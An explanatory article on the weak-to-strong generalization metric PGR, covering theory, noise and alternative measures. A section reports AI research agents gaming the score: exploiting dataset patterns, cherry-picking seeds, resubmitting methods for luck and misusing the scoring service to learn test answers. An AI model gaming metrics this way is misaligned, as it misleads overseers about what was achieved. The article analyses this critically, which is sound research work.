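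W also has a practical advantage, because Z can change by tens of points with the prompt, as the GSM8K results show. Finding the best prompt usually takes correct answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have, so it could be unfair to compare a student trained only on weak labels with a baseline that uses a heavily tuned prompt.

However, Burns and colleagues also ask whether weak supervision can *elicit* a strong model's abilities. Answering this causal question requires a comparison with the same model without the weak labels. Reporting Z next to W, S and C takes no extra training and lets readers answer both questions, provided the paper also gives the prompt.

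### Supervisors with the same accuracy but different mistakes

Even if weak labels clearly helped in one experiment, another equally accurate supervisor might help less, because it also matters which examples the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose 30% of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong. If the errors are random, about 70% of the labels are right in any large group of similar questions, so a student that learns the general pattern learns the correct answers. If the errors all fall on the longest questions, the student can learn to answer long questions wrongly. Its accuracy is then 70%, the same as the supervisor's, so its PGR is 0.

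Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes on the science questions in SciQ. The supervisor was a probe that used only some of the features in a model's internal activity, while the student used all of them and so could copy the supervisor exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves. When they instead added random errors to a supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, having learned to ignore the random errors but not the supervisor's own.

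Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned students on several sets of artificial labels, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. Depending on the set, the errors fell on random examples, the longest or shortest prompts, the examples that the ceiling model was least sure about, or those that it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between these sets. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students started to copy them much sooner than they copied a real weak model's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. As Burns and colleagues point out, random errors make it easy to get a high PGR, but human errors are unlikely to be random.

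Another experiment kept the supervisor's errors the same but made them trivial to copy. The researchers added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asked what the model thought. The average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence term, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. This is an extreme case, because a student could match its supervisor exactly by repeating the answer in the prompt, but it shows that a high PGR can depend on the supervisor's mistakes being hard for the student to copy.

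Real supervisors show a similar pattern. In *Great Models Think Alike*, students gained less on tasks where their mistakes before training overlapped more with the supervisor's. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the raw correlation may reflect that difference. Jeon and colleagues had the supervisor label images unlike those it had trained on. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur to ordinary photographs, the student did worse than its supervisor in 11 of 19 cases.

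A PGR of 0.5 with one supervisor therefore doesn't predict 0.5 with another, even if both are right 70% of the time. A training method's benefit may not carry over either, since the confidence term added about 0.6 to PGR on the original tasks but only 0.04 when copying the supervisor was trivial. The student's accuracy is more informative about the strong model itself. If a student reaches 80% with one supervisor's labels, the strong model can reach about 80% on that task, so a student that reaches only 72% with another supervisor's labels has fallen short of what the model can do.

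## What mathematical models predict about the score

An experiment measures the PGR that one method reaches with particular models and labels. Theorists study mathematical models simple enough that they can calculate the student's error in advance, and sometimes the highest PGR any student could reach.

They usually write PGR with excess risk, the expected error above the lowest possible. If RW, RS and RC are the excess risks of the supervisor, student and ceiling, then

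PGR = (RW − RS) / (RW − RC)

The subtractions are reversed because a lower risk is better. Each risk is an average over all the training sets and test questions that could have been drawn, so this PGR has no sampling noise.

Most of this work measures error as squared error, the squared difference between a model's output and the correct value. Theorists like it because they can split it into parts with different causes, but a model with lower squared error can also have lower accuracy. Suppose the correct output is 1 on each of ten questions, and any output above 0.5 counts as correct.

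| Model | Outputs | Accuracy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.9 on seven, 0.4 on three | 70% | 0.115 |
| Student | 0.6 on eight, 0.4 on two | 80% | 0.200 |
| Ceiling | 0.9 on nine, 0.4 on one | 90% | 0.045 |

PGR is 0.5 when calculated from accuracy and about −1.2 from squared error. The student is right more often than its supervisor, but its outputs are further from 1 on average.

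### Supervisors that learned from noisy labels

A supervisor can make mistakes because it trained on few, noisy labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* analyses this case by treating fine-tuning as linear regression. Pretraining gives each model a fixed set of features, which are numbers it computes from an input, and fine-tuning only chooses each feature's weight. This is a fair approximation if fine-tuning changes a large model only slightly.

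A model's *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent feature directions it needs to represent the task accurately. This is dW for the supervisor and dS for the student. Stronger models often need fewer directions. For example, one model might recognise a car's make from the logo, which takes few features, and another from the overall design, which takes many. The analysis also uses the overlap k between the two sets of directions, which ranges from 0, when they have nothing in common, to at most the smaller of dW and dS.

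In the directions that the two models share, the student copies the supervisor's errors, and more weak labels don't help. In the supervisor's other directions, its errors look like random noise to the student, so they average out as the number of weak labels, N, grows. If the features can represent the task almost perfectly, this gives

PGR ≥ 1 − [k + (dW − k) × dS/N] / dW

High PGR is therefore guaranteed when the overlap is a small part of the supervisor's dimensions and the student has many more weak labels than dimensions. With dW = 200, dS = 100 and 1,000 weak labels, PGR is at least 0.855 if the overlap is 10 and at least 0.495 if the overlap is 90. Unlimited weak labels would raise these lower bounds to 0.95 and 0.55.

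The ceiling doesn't appear in this inequality. According to a footnote in the paper, the ceiling's performance is only a reference in the PGR formula and doesn't affect the rest of the analysis. Excess risk can't be negative, so a ceiling with zero risk gives the largest possible gap. If the student beats its supervisor, a guarantee that holds for that ceiling also holds for any worse ceiling that still beats the supervisor.

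The analysis also predicts that giving the supervisor more correct labels can lower PGR. Extra labels reduce the errors caused by noise, which a student is good at removing, but leave the errors caused by inadequate features. The researchers saw this when they trained models to estimate people's ages from 23,708 face photographs. As the supervisor got more labels, the student's error fell steadily, but its PGR also fell because the ceiling improved faster than the student. Choosing the supervisor's training set by PGR would therefore have produced a worse student.

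Experiments tested the predictions about overlap on artificial regression problems, where the overlap could be set to 10, 50 or 90. The measured errors followed the predicted curves, and less overlap gave a higher PGR. When label noise was reduced to about the size of the errors from inadequate features, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

On the face photographs, the student was CLIP ViT-B/32 and the supervisors were five ResNets, all pretrained image models. PGR tended to be higher with the three larger ResNets, where the reported overlap was about 58% of the supervisor's dimensions, than with the two smaller ones, where it was about 86%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the overlap was measured after a random rotation that erases any real alignment between the features. The researchers used the rotation to match feature lists of different lengths, and the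 result depends only on the numbers of dimensions. For ResNet50, multiplying the two intrinsic dimensions and dividing by the length of the shorter feature list gives 443 × 522 / 768 = 301.1, and the reported overlap is 301.06. The same calculation reproduces the other four overlaps to within 0.2%. The artificial problems are therefore the better test of whether overlap matters.

The prediction about noise has better support from real data. Adding random errors to the age labels raised PGR, as did adding them to the labels for images of handwritten digits and sentences from film reviews. A badly labelled dataset could therefore produce a higher PGR than a clean one even if the student is no better.

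### A limit set by the supervisor's error

Some supervisors make mistakes because they are too small to represent the right answer, however much data they have. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case in two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer and the first keeps its random starting values. The supervisor has few units and trains on unlimited correctly labeled data, while the student has many more units but trains only on the supervisor's labels. The paper proves that the student can still outperform its supervisor, even though neither model is pretrained.

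They also prove that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. This rests on three assumptions:

- The error is squared error.
- The correct values are scaled so that a model which always outputs 0 has an error of 1.
- Neither model could get closer to its training labels just by shrinking all its outputs towards 0.

The bound holds for any features, including pretrained ones, and for many training methods. A student trained by a supervisor that is barely better than chance therefore can't reach a small error.

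To see where the square comes from, suppose that the supervisor's error is 0.30 and that it has fitted the correct values as closely as its features allow. Its outputs are then the correct values scaled down to 70%, plus an unrelated pattern. The scaling accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of the error, and the unrelated pattern accounts for the other 0.21. A student can avoid learning the unrelated pattern, but it cannot correct the scaling from the weak labels alone, which leaves it with an error of 0.09, the square of the supervisor's. A student whose features lie at a favourable angle can do slightly better, which is why the general bound includes the factor of three quarters.

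If the ceiling model makes no errors, PGR is 1 − RS/RW, where RS is the student's error and RW is its supervisor's. If the student's error can't be lower than the square of its supervisor's, then its PGR can't be higher than 1 − RW.

| Supervisor error | Lowest student error | Highest PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

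With the factor of three quarters, the limits for supervisor errors of 0.30 and 0.10 would be 0.775 and 0.925.

The same PGR can therefore represent different levels of success for supervisors of different quality. The table shows that 0.70 is the highest possible PGR when the supervisor's error is 0.30. When the supervisor's error is 0.10, a PGR of 0.70 means that the student's error is 0.03, three times the lowest possible. PGR can also rise with better supervisors just because the highest possible PGR rises, even if the training method gets no closer to it.

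These limits assume that the ceiling model makes no errors. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the ceiling's is 0.05, the highest possible PGR is 0.21/0.25 = 0.84. If the ceiling's error is instead 0.12, the highest possible PGR is 0.21/0.18, or about 1.17.

### When students reach the limit

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) works out when a student can get this close. It uses the same kind of networks, with an infinitely wide student, and derives formulas that approximate the errors when the inputs have many dimensions. In these formulas, the student's error is never below the square of the supervisor's, so the factor multiplying the square is 1 instead of three quarters.

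The inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the correct values are a pattern on that sphere. A pattern's degree measures how complicated it is. A supervisor needs more than about d² units to learn a pattern of degree 2, and more than about d⁴ for one of degree 4. The student starts with outputs of 0 and learns simple patterns first, and each further degree takes roughly d times as long. Most of the supervisor's errors are in patterns near the limit of what it can represent, so the student should stop training after it has learned the correct pattern and before it starts learning those errors.

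The table shows how the errors shrink as d grows, ignoring constant factors, when the student stops at the best time.

| Correct pattern | Supervisor's units | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | d³ | 1/d | 1/d² |
| Degree 2, with a tiny part of degree 4 | d⁵ | 1/d³ | 1/d⁵ |
| Degree 2, with a small part of degree 4 | d³ | 1/d | 1/d |
| Degree 4 | d³ | does not shrink | does not shrink |

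In the first row, the student's error is the square of the supervisor's, so it reaches the limit. This happens for any pattern of a single degree that the supervisor has enough units to learn.

The student in the second row improves a lot but falls short of the square, which would be 1/d⁶. By the time it has learned the degree-4 part, it has also started to copy the supervisor's errors on the degree-2 part, so no single stopping time works for both parts.

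In the third row, the supervisor has too few units to learn the degree-4 part, so the weak labels contain almost no information about it. The student can remove most of the supervisor's other errors, but this reduces the total error only by a constant factor. In the last row, both the supervisor and the student learn almost nothing.

PGR ranks the first two students in the wrong order for judging how close each came to its limit. With a perfect ceiling and d = 100, and ignoring constant factors, the first student's PGR is 0.99 and the second's is 0.9999, although only the first reached its limit. Medvedev and colleagues also consider PGR too coarse for comparing such results.

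Oliveira and Paquette's results depend on the unproved assumption that the random features behave like normally distributed ones when d is large. Their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas.

### Why these students don't copy their supervisors

In Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, a student trained indefinitely ends up with the same error as its supervisor, so its PGR falls to 0. Burns and colleagues expected this outcome for naive training on unlimited data.

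The theorems allow higher scores because something prevents the student from imitating the supervisor perfectly. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, the student's limited capacity prevents this. The student can't represent patterns outside its own features, so it can't copy the supervisor's errors in those patterns, even with unlimited weak labels. If the student's features included all of the supervisor's, k would equal dW and the guaranteed PGR would be 0.

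The students in the random feature networks are large enough to copy their supervisors, but early stopping keeps them from doing so. The best stopping time depends on the degree of the correct pattern, and someone with only weak labels might not know that degree.

### Why the limit doesn't apply to accuracy

The limit of 0.70 for a supervisor error of 0.30 doesn't apply to a language model that gets 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Suppose the correct value is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the sign of the output is the model's answer. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and always equally confident, its squared error is lowest, at 0.84, when its outputs are +0.4 and −0.4. The limit on PGR in squared error would then be 0.16.

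PGR measured in accuracy has no such limit. The student in the earlier example, whose outputs were the correct values scaled down to 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. But every output has the right sign, so its accuracy is 100%. If the ceiling is also perfect, the student's PGR is 1 in accuracy but at most 0.70 in squared error.

Theories of classification reach different conclusions from the squared-error bound. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses a simplified classification problem in which the weak labels become almost random as the problem grows. Depending on the conditions, the student either succeeds, which the squared-error bound would rule out, or ends up guessing too. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that, in classification, a student improves on its supervisor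 when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

The squared-error bound is also hard to apply to language models because it assumes that the student's outputs start at 0. The student can have pretrained features, but all its information about the correct values must come from the weak labels. A pretrained language model may answer many questions correctly before it is trained on any weak labels. If it already answered all of them correctly and barely changed in training, its error would be close to 0 however bad its supervisor was.

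## What happened when AI agents optimised the score

In the theoretical work, researchers choose a student and then calculate its PGR. In an experiment published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues instead had AI agents search for training methods that would maximise PGR. They gave the agents a weak supervisor, a strong model and a server that returned PGR scores.

The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel. Each could write code and train models in its own sandbox, an isolated workspace. They posted findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools to examine a model's internal activity, or changing how much each training example counts. The agents then chose their own experiments.

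### The models and the tests

Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the performance gap was large, the supervisor did better than chance on the tasks, and both models were small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. The large gap also limits how much PGR magnifies noise.

They built three testbeds, each with two possible answers per item.

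| Testbed | What the model judges | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two chatbot answers is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths | Whether a solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Whether a program is correct | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

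The in-distribution test uses the same kind of data as training. The out-of-distribution test uses different sources or harder problems, and is meant to identify students that have learned only the quirks of their training data.

Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes. An agent could send its student's predictions to the server for scoring any number of times. The researchers also tried to remove patterns that would give the answers away. In the code testbed, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, so that a model couldn't do well just by labelling programs for hard problems as incorrect. The agents still found so many ways around the maths and code tasks that the researchers ran the main search only on chat preferences and used the other two testbeds to check the results.

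### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning, on the chat task, four methods from earlier papers. The first was plain training on weak labels, and the second used only the labels that the supervisor was confident about. The third relied on the strong model's zero-shot answers, and the fourth trained the strong model to write critiques to help the supervisor judge better. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

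The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. With the W and C of the running example, this would raise the student's accuracy from 74.6% to 89.4%. The work took about 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents had the code for those methods and were free to invent new ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison", which seems right. It shows the agents' progress from that starting point, but we don't know how well two people would have done with the same freedom and 800 hours.

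One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, made little use of the weak labels. Without using any labels, it looked for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that separated better answers from worse ones. It then used the weak labels to determine which side of the pattern meant "better" and to help decide which training examples should count most. After a round of ordinary training, it adjusted the model to be confident and to give the same verdict when the two answers were swapped. It repeated this with 16 different seeds and combined the 16 models' predictions. Combining models usually raises accuracy whatever labels they were trained on, so a matched ceiling for this method would also combine 16 models.

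Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, prompted the untrained strong model to choose between two answers, using several prompts and both answer orders. It then estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong, and trained the student on a mixture of the weak labels and the strong model's choices. The mixture gave most of the weight to the strong model's choices where the supervisor seemed unreliable.

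Wen and colleagues allowed methods like these because they wanted to bring out the strong model's abilities by any legitimate means. But PGR is zero when the strong model only matches the supervisor's score, so a high value doesn't show how much the supervisor contributed.

### Transfer to maths, code and a production model

To test whether the methods worked outside the chat data, the researchers applied two of them to maths and code. They let themselves tune settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove parts of the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second, which relied on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

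The PGR of 0.94 on maths is probably the best evidence that the agents found something useful, because we would not expect a method that had only fitted the chat test to do well there. The result on code is harder to interpret. A PGR of 0.47 is a success compared with the baselines, but it is half the performance gap below the earlier 0.97.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think the gain was so small because they had the model choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first, which produced preferences too weak to correct the labels.

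Accounts of this trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* accordingly reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. The technical account by Wen and colleagues says it was the method with a PGR of 0.78. If that is correct, the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The result is still a reason for caution, because a method that recovered more than three quarters of the gap between two small models had no measurable effect on a large one.

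### Higher scores without better learning

PGR depends only on W, S and C, so a correct test answer raises it by the same amount no matter how the student, or the agent running the student, got that answer.

On the maths testbed, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It could then ignore the supervisor and judge each solution by whether it ended in that answer. On the code testbed, the researchers had collected programs from many different language models so that the style of any one model wouldn't matter. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that had probably written them, and which groups contained more correct programs. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which is a sensible way to check code but involves neither the supervisor nor the student.

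The out-of-distribution tests didn't reveal this. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the maths and code data also scored well on those tests, presumably because the tests contained the same patterns. For example, the most common answer to a competition problem can be the right one whether the problem comes from the training source or the AIME.

Other agents picked random seeds that happened to score well. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the version with the highest test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Some agents also misused the scoring service to learn correct test answers.

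None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. That removes the blatant cases, but selecting results, for example by choosing the better of two seeds, is a matter of degree, and ordinary research involves some of it too.

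### How much luck adds

Suppose 100 attempts all have a true PGR of 0.5, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.08, which is about what the running example gives with 1,000 test questions. Anyone who reports only the highest score will, on average, report about 0.70.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general rule. If the attempts are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score is too high, on average, by the standard error multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of attempts. The factor is 1.03 for 4 attempts and 1.77 for 16. The same calculation gives 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

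| Number of attempts | Expected excess in the best PGR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |

Most of the excess comes from the first few dozen attempts, and it grows slowly after that. Errors that all the attempts share don't add to it, because they don't affect which attempt scores highest. If half of the variance came from shared errors, such as an error in the ceiling, the excess for 100 attempts would be 0.14 instead of 0.20.

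Luck also matters less when some attempts are truly better than others. If the true PGRs had a standard deviation of 0.24, three times the standard error, the best of 100 attempts would score about 0.63 above the average, and only about 0.06 of that would be luck. The agents' methods clearly did differ in quality. The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is also more than nine standard errors of 0.08, so picking the luckiest of many equally good attempts can't explain it. Luck could more easily explain the difference between 0.93 and 0.97.

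Repeated selection on the same test is harder to analyse, because each round builds on the winner of the last. Hu and Tang measured its effect in a different kind of search, in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version only if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on questions not used for selection by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On a gap of 20 points, overstating S by 1 to 5 points would add 0.05 to 0.25 to PGR.

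Hu and Tang also tested a remedy, which was to score the first and current versions on 64 questions that the search had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. With a 20-point gap, that would be an error of 0.3 in PGR, so a fresh test for PGR needs many more than 64 questions.

### Choosing with the correct labels

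A lucky seed can produce a model that really is better, and a fresh set of questions would confirm it. But choosing that model by its score requires the correct labels. Weak-to-strong training is supposed to work without them, so a real supervisor couldn't have made the same choice.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how much one such choice, when to stop training, affected PGR. On language tasks, stopping at the highest ground-truth test accuracy raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 points compared with stopping by agreement with weak labels, which is the fairer comparison. On reward modelling, it raised PGR by about 5 points. In the running example, 15 points of PGR would take the student from 80% to 83%.

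They note that noise may slightly inflate the best accuracies. Most of the gain is probably still real, because students with much weaker supervisors often got worse late in training.

The size of the advantage also depends on the training method. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, choosing the checkpoint by ground truth instead of weak labels added about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence term, which reduces how often the student copies the supervisor's errors. Choosing every method's checkpoint by ground truth would therefore understate the benefit of the confidence term.

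This was one decision per training run, whereas the agents could check the test score for every seed, setting and idea over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring had turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between models and so can't also use for an unbiased test of the one they choose.

Testing on new questions from the same dataset would correct for luck, but not for choices that fit the method to that dataset. Wen and colleagues conclude that future work should test the agents' ideas on entirely held-out datasets, as they did with maths and code. They also suggest having agents work on several datasets during the search. For a strict test, researchers would fix the whole method, including the rules for choosing seeds and stopping, then run it on a held-out dataset and look at the correct labels only at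 the end.

Some later studies keep the final test out of the search in this way. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents have 12 hours to improve a scientific model. Their containers hold no test data, and only the operator runs the final evaluation, after the search has ended. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had coding agents develop software to process Quran recitations. When the agents knew about a held-out portion of the data, they stopped memorising answers, and a seemingly decisive difference between the agents' raw scores disappeared.

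### Was PGR a good target?

PGR sped up the research because agents could test an idea and get a score without waiting for a person to judge the work. Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" for this reason. Optimising the score also led the agents to methods that the researchers hadn't expected to work, and at least one of these methods did well on data it wasn't developed on.

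PGR rewarded anything that raised S, including shortcuts that made no use of the supervisor. A person comparing a few training methods can usually be trusted not to run the test programs and report the result as weak-to-strong learning. An agent searching for hundreds of hours will try many more things, and the formula gives it no reason to avoid those that don't test weak-to-strong generalization.

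The results therefore support using PGR to search for methods, but not using the highest score from the search to measure success. The transfer scores of 0.94 and 0.47 are a better guide than the 0.97 to what the agents achieved, although they could also be a little high if the researchers used test scores to tune the settings.

No independent group seems to have published a replication, though the code and datasets are public. Outside criticism has mostly concerned what the result implies for automated research in general. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* as an example of agents optimising against an alignment metric. They argue that people still have to do the hardest part, judging whether the agents are gaming the metric and whether the results hold beyond the experiment. They also expect that training AI systems to win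 human approval will leave mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Similarly, the tricks that got through with PGR were the ones nobody had thought to block.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research with no score to optimise. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had drawn conclusions from small, hand-picked datasets and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, the contrast suggests that a clear score such as PGR contributed a lot to the earlier success.

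### The follow-up used a different score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported a larger study in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). There was no weak supervisor, so PGR didn't apply. They used what they call the closed fraction:

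(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the same model's score before training, and the optimum is a perfect score. The formula has the same form as PGR, but both reference points differ. If the strong model in the running example scored 78% before training and 80% after, its closed fraction would be 2/22, or 0.09, compared with a PGR of 0.5. Using a perfect score as the optimum removes the need for a ceiling model, although a model may be unable to reach that score.

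The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the performance gap they closed on each. Three fractions of 0.6 give a score of 0.6, while fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have the same ordinary average but give a score of 0. Agents therefore couldn't make up for failing one benchmark by excelling on the others. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

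They also changed the scoring. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test questions. Another benchmark stayed hidden from them throughout. On all ten problems, the method that came first in the visible ranking also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

Luck still affected the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the top score among roughly 150 methods is "biased upwards". They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 flagged methods, a rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

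## Measures proposed beside or instead of PGR

Chen and colleagues' closed fraction changes both of PGR's reference points. Other papers change only one, skip the division, or compare the models' answers question by question. To compare these measures on the running example (W = 70%, S = 80%, C = 90%), suppose that the strong model scores Z = 75% when only prompted and F = 78% after training on the few correct labels available.

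### Accuracies and differences

The student's accuracy (80% in the running example) and its gain over the supervisor (S − W = 10 points) can be calculated without a ceiling. Neither is divided by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so a small gap doesn't magnify their noise. With 1,000 test questions and independent errors, the standard error of the gain is 1.9 points in the running example and 2.0 points when the supervisor, student and ceiling score 70%, 71% and 72%. The standard error of PGR rises from 0.08 to 0.88 between the same two cases.

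The drawback is that neither number shows how much the student could have gained, so they aren't comparable across tasks.

The shortfall that Le and colleagues report is C − S, which is also 10 points here. It is most useful when a student trains on one dataset and takes its test on another, because they can then split it:

C₂ − S = (C₂ − C₁) + (C₁ − S)

C₁ is a strong model trained on correct labels for the student's training dataset, and C₂ is a strong model trained on correct labels for the dataset the test is drawn from. All models are scored on that second dataset. If C₂ scores 90%, C₁ 84% and the student 80%, the change of dataset accounts for 6 of the 10 points the student loses relative to C₂, and the weak labels account for the other 4. A single PGR with C₂ as the ceiling would attribute all 10 points to the weak labels.

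*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), which is about how models learn from examples in general, measures the gain over the same model before training. In the running example, this is S − Z = 5 points. The paper also divides the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (S − Z) / (100% − Z) = 5/25 = 0.20

Normalized gain is the closed fraction with a perfect score as the optimum. In the running example, the ceiling model has a normalized gain of only 15/25, or 0.60, so a reader who sees the student's 0.20 may underestimate the student's performance.

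### Supervision gap recovered

Another way to credit training only with what it added is to keep PGR's ceiling and replace the supervisor's score with that of the untrained strong model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this for a related problem. They gave models correctly labelled easy questions, such as high-school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. Their measure is

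supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three scores come from the same strong model on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" are its scores after training on easy and hard questions, respectively, and "Unsupervised" is its zero-shot score. The zero-shot score is the zero point because the untrained strong models did much better than trained smaller models.

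For weak labels, the corresponding formula is (S − Z) / (C − Z), which gives 5/15 = 0.33 in the running example. The prompted model already has a PGR of 0.25, and training recovers a third of the remaining 0.75, raising PGR to 0.5. The two measures can differ much more. The OLMo2-13B student had a PGR of 0.83, but it was only 0.9 points better than the untrained model, while the ceiling was 7.4 points better than the untrained model, so this formula gives 0.12.

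Hase and colleagues usually found scores between 70% and 100%. With Llama-2-70B and ten or fewer examples in the prompt, easy examples worked nearly as well as hard ones. On college science and maths questions, the score was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because the measure still divides by a gap. With 95% confidence intervals, the result was 0.97 ± 0.59 on 603 college questions from MMLU and 0.72 ± 0.93 on 427 hard questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions. The p-value was 0.08 for both, so neither is significantly above zero at the usual 5% level, although the paper describes its results as statistically significant. Testing on questions of every difficulty narrowed the intervals to ± 0.27 and ± 0.32. Hase and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling both the test questions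 and the training runs, which accounts for more of the noise than most published error bars for PGR do.

The prompted score is an unstable zero point here too. On GSM8K, Llama-2-70B scored 4.8% zero-shot and 56.2% with eight worked examples. Hase and colleagues tested whether easy examples only showed the model how to format an answer. On MMLU and StrategyQA, they tried trivial examples in the right format, such as a question about which of four things is usually yellow. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the format wasn't the whole explanation on those two datasets.

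### Reasoning gap recovered

Researchers have replaced PGR's ceiling as well as its zero point. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* sets the ceiling at the strong model's performance after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the correct answer. Its measure, reasoning gap recovered, otherwise uses the same formula as PGR. If reinforcement learning brought the strong model in the running example to 95%, reasoning gap recovered would be 10/25 = 0.40.

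The researchers tested whether fine-tuning students on the written reasoning of smaller supervisor models that had already had reinforcement learning could replace a more expensive method. In one version, the student trained on all of the supervisor's solutions, and in another, only on those with the correct final answer. On 500 MATH problems, the student Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 60.2% before training and had a ceiling of 80.2%.

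| Supervisor | Solutions used | W | S | Reasoning gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | All | 32.2% | 52.0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Correct answers only | 32.2% | 69.2% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All | 59.0% | 71.2% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct answers only | 59.0% | 79.0% | 94% |

The abstract highlights the 94% result, but the researchers used correct answers to filter the solutions for that student. Without the filter, the student recovered 58%. In the first row, training made the student 8.2 points worse, yet the measure still gives it 41%.

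The researchers take a value above 1 to mean that the student did better than the same model trained with reinforcement learning. This is correct when the ceiling scores higher than the supervisor, but the student's lead can be tiny. On the same MATH test, a 14-billion-parameter student had a value of 107% because it solved one more problem than its ceiling.

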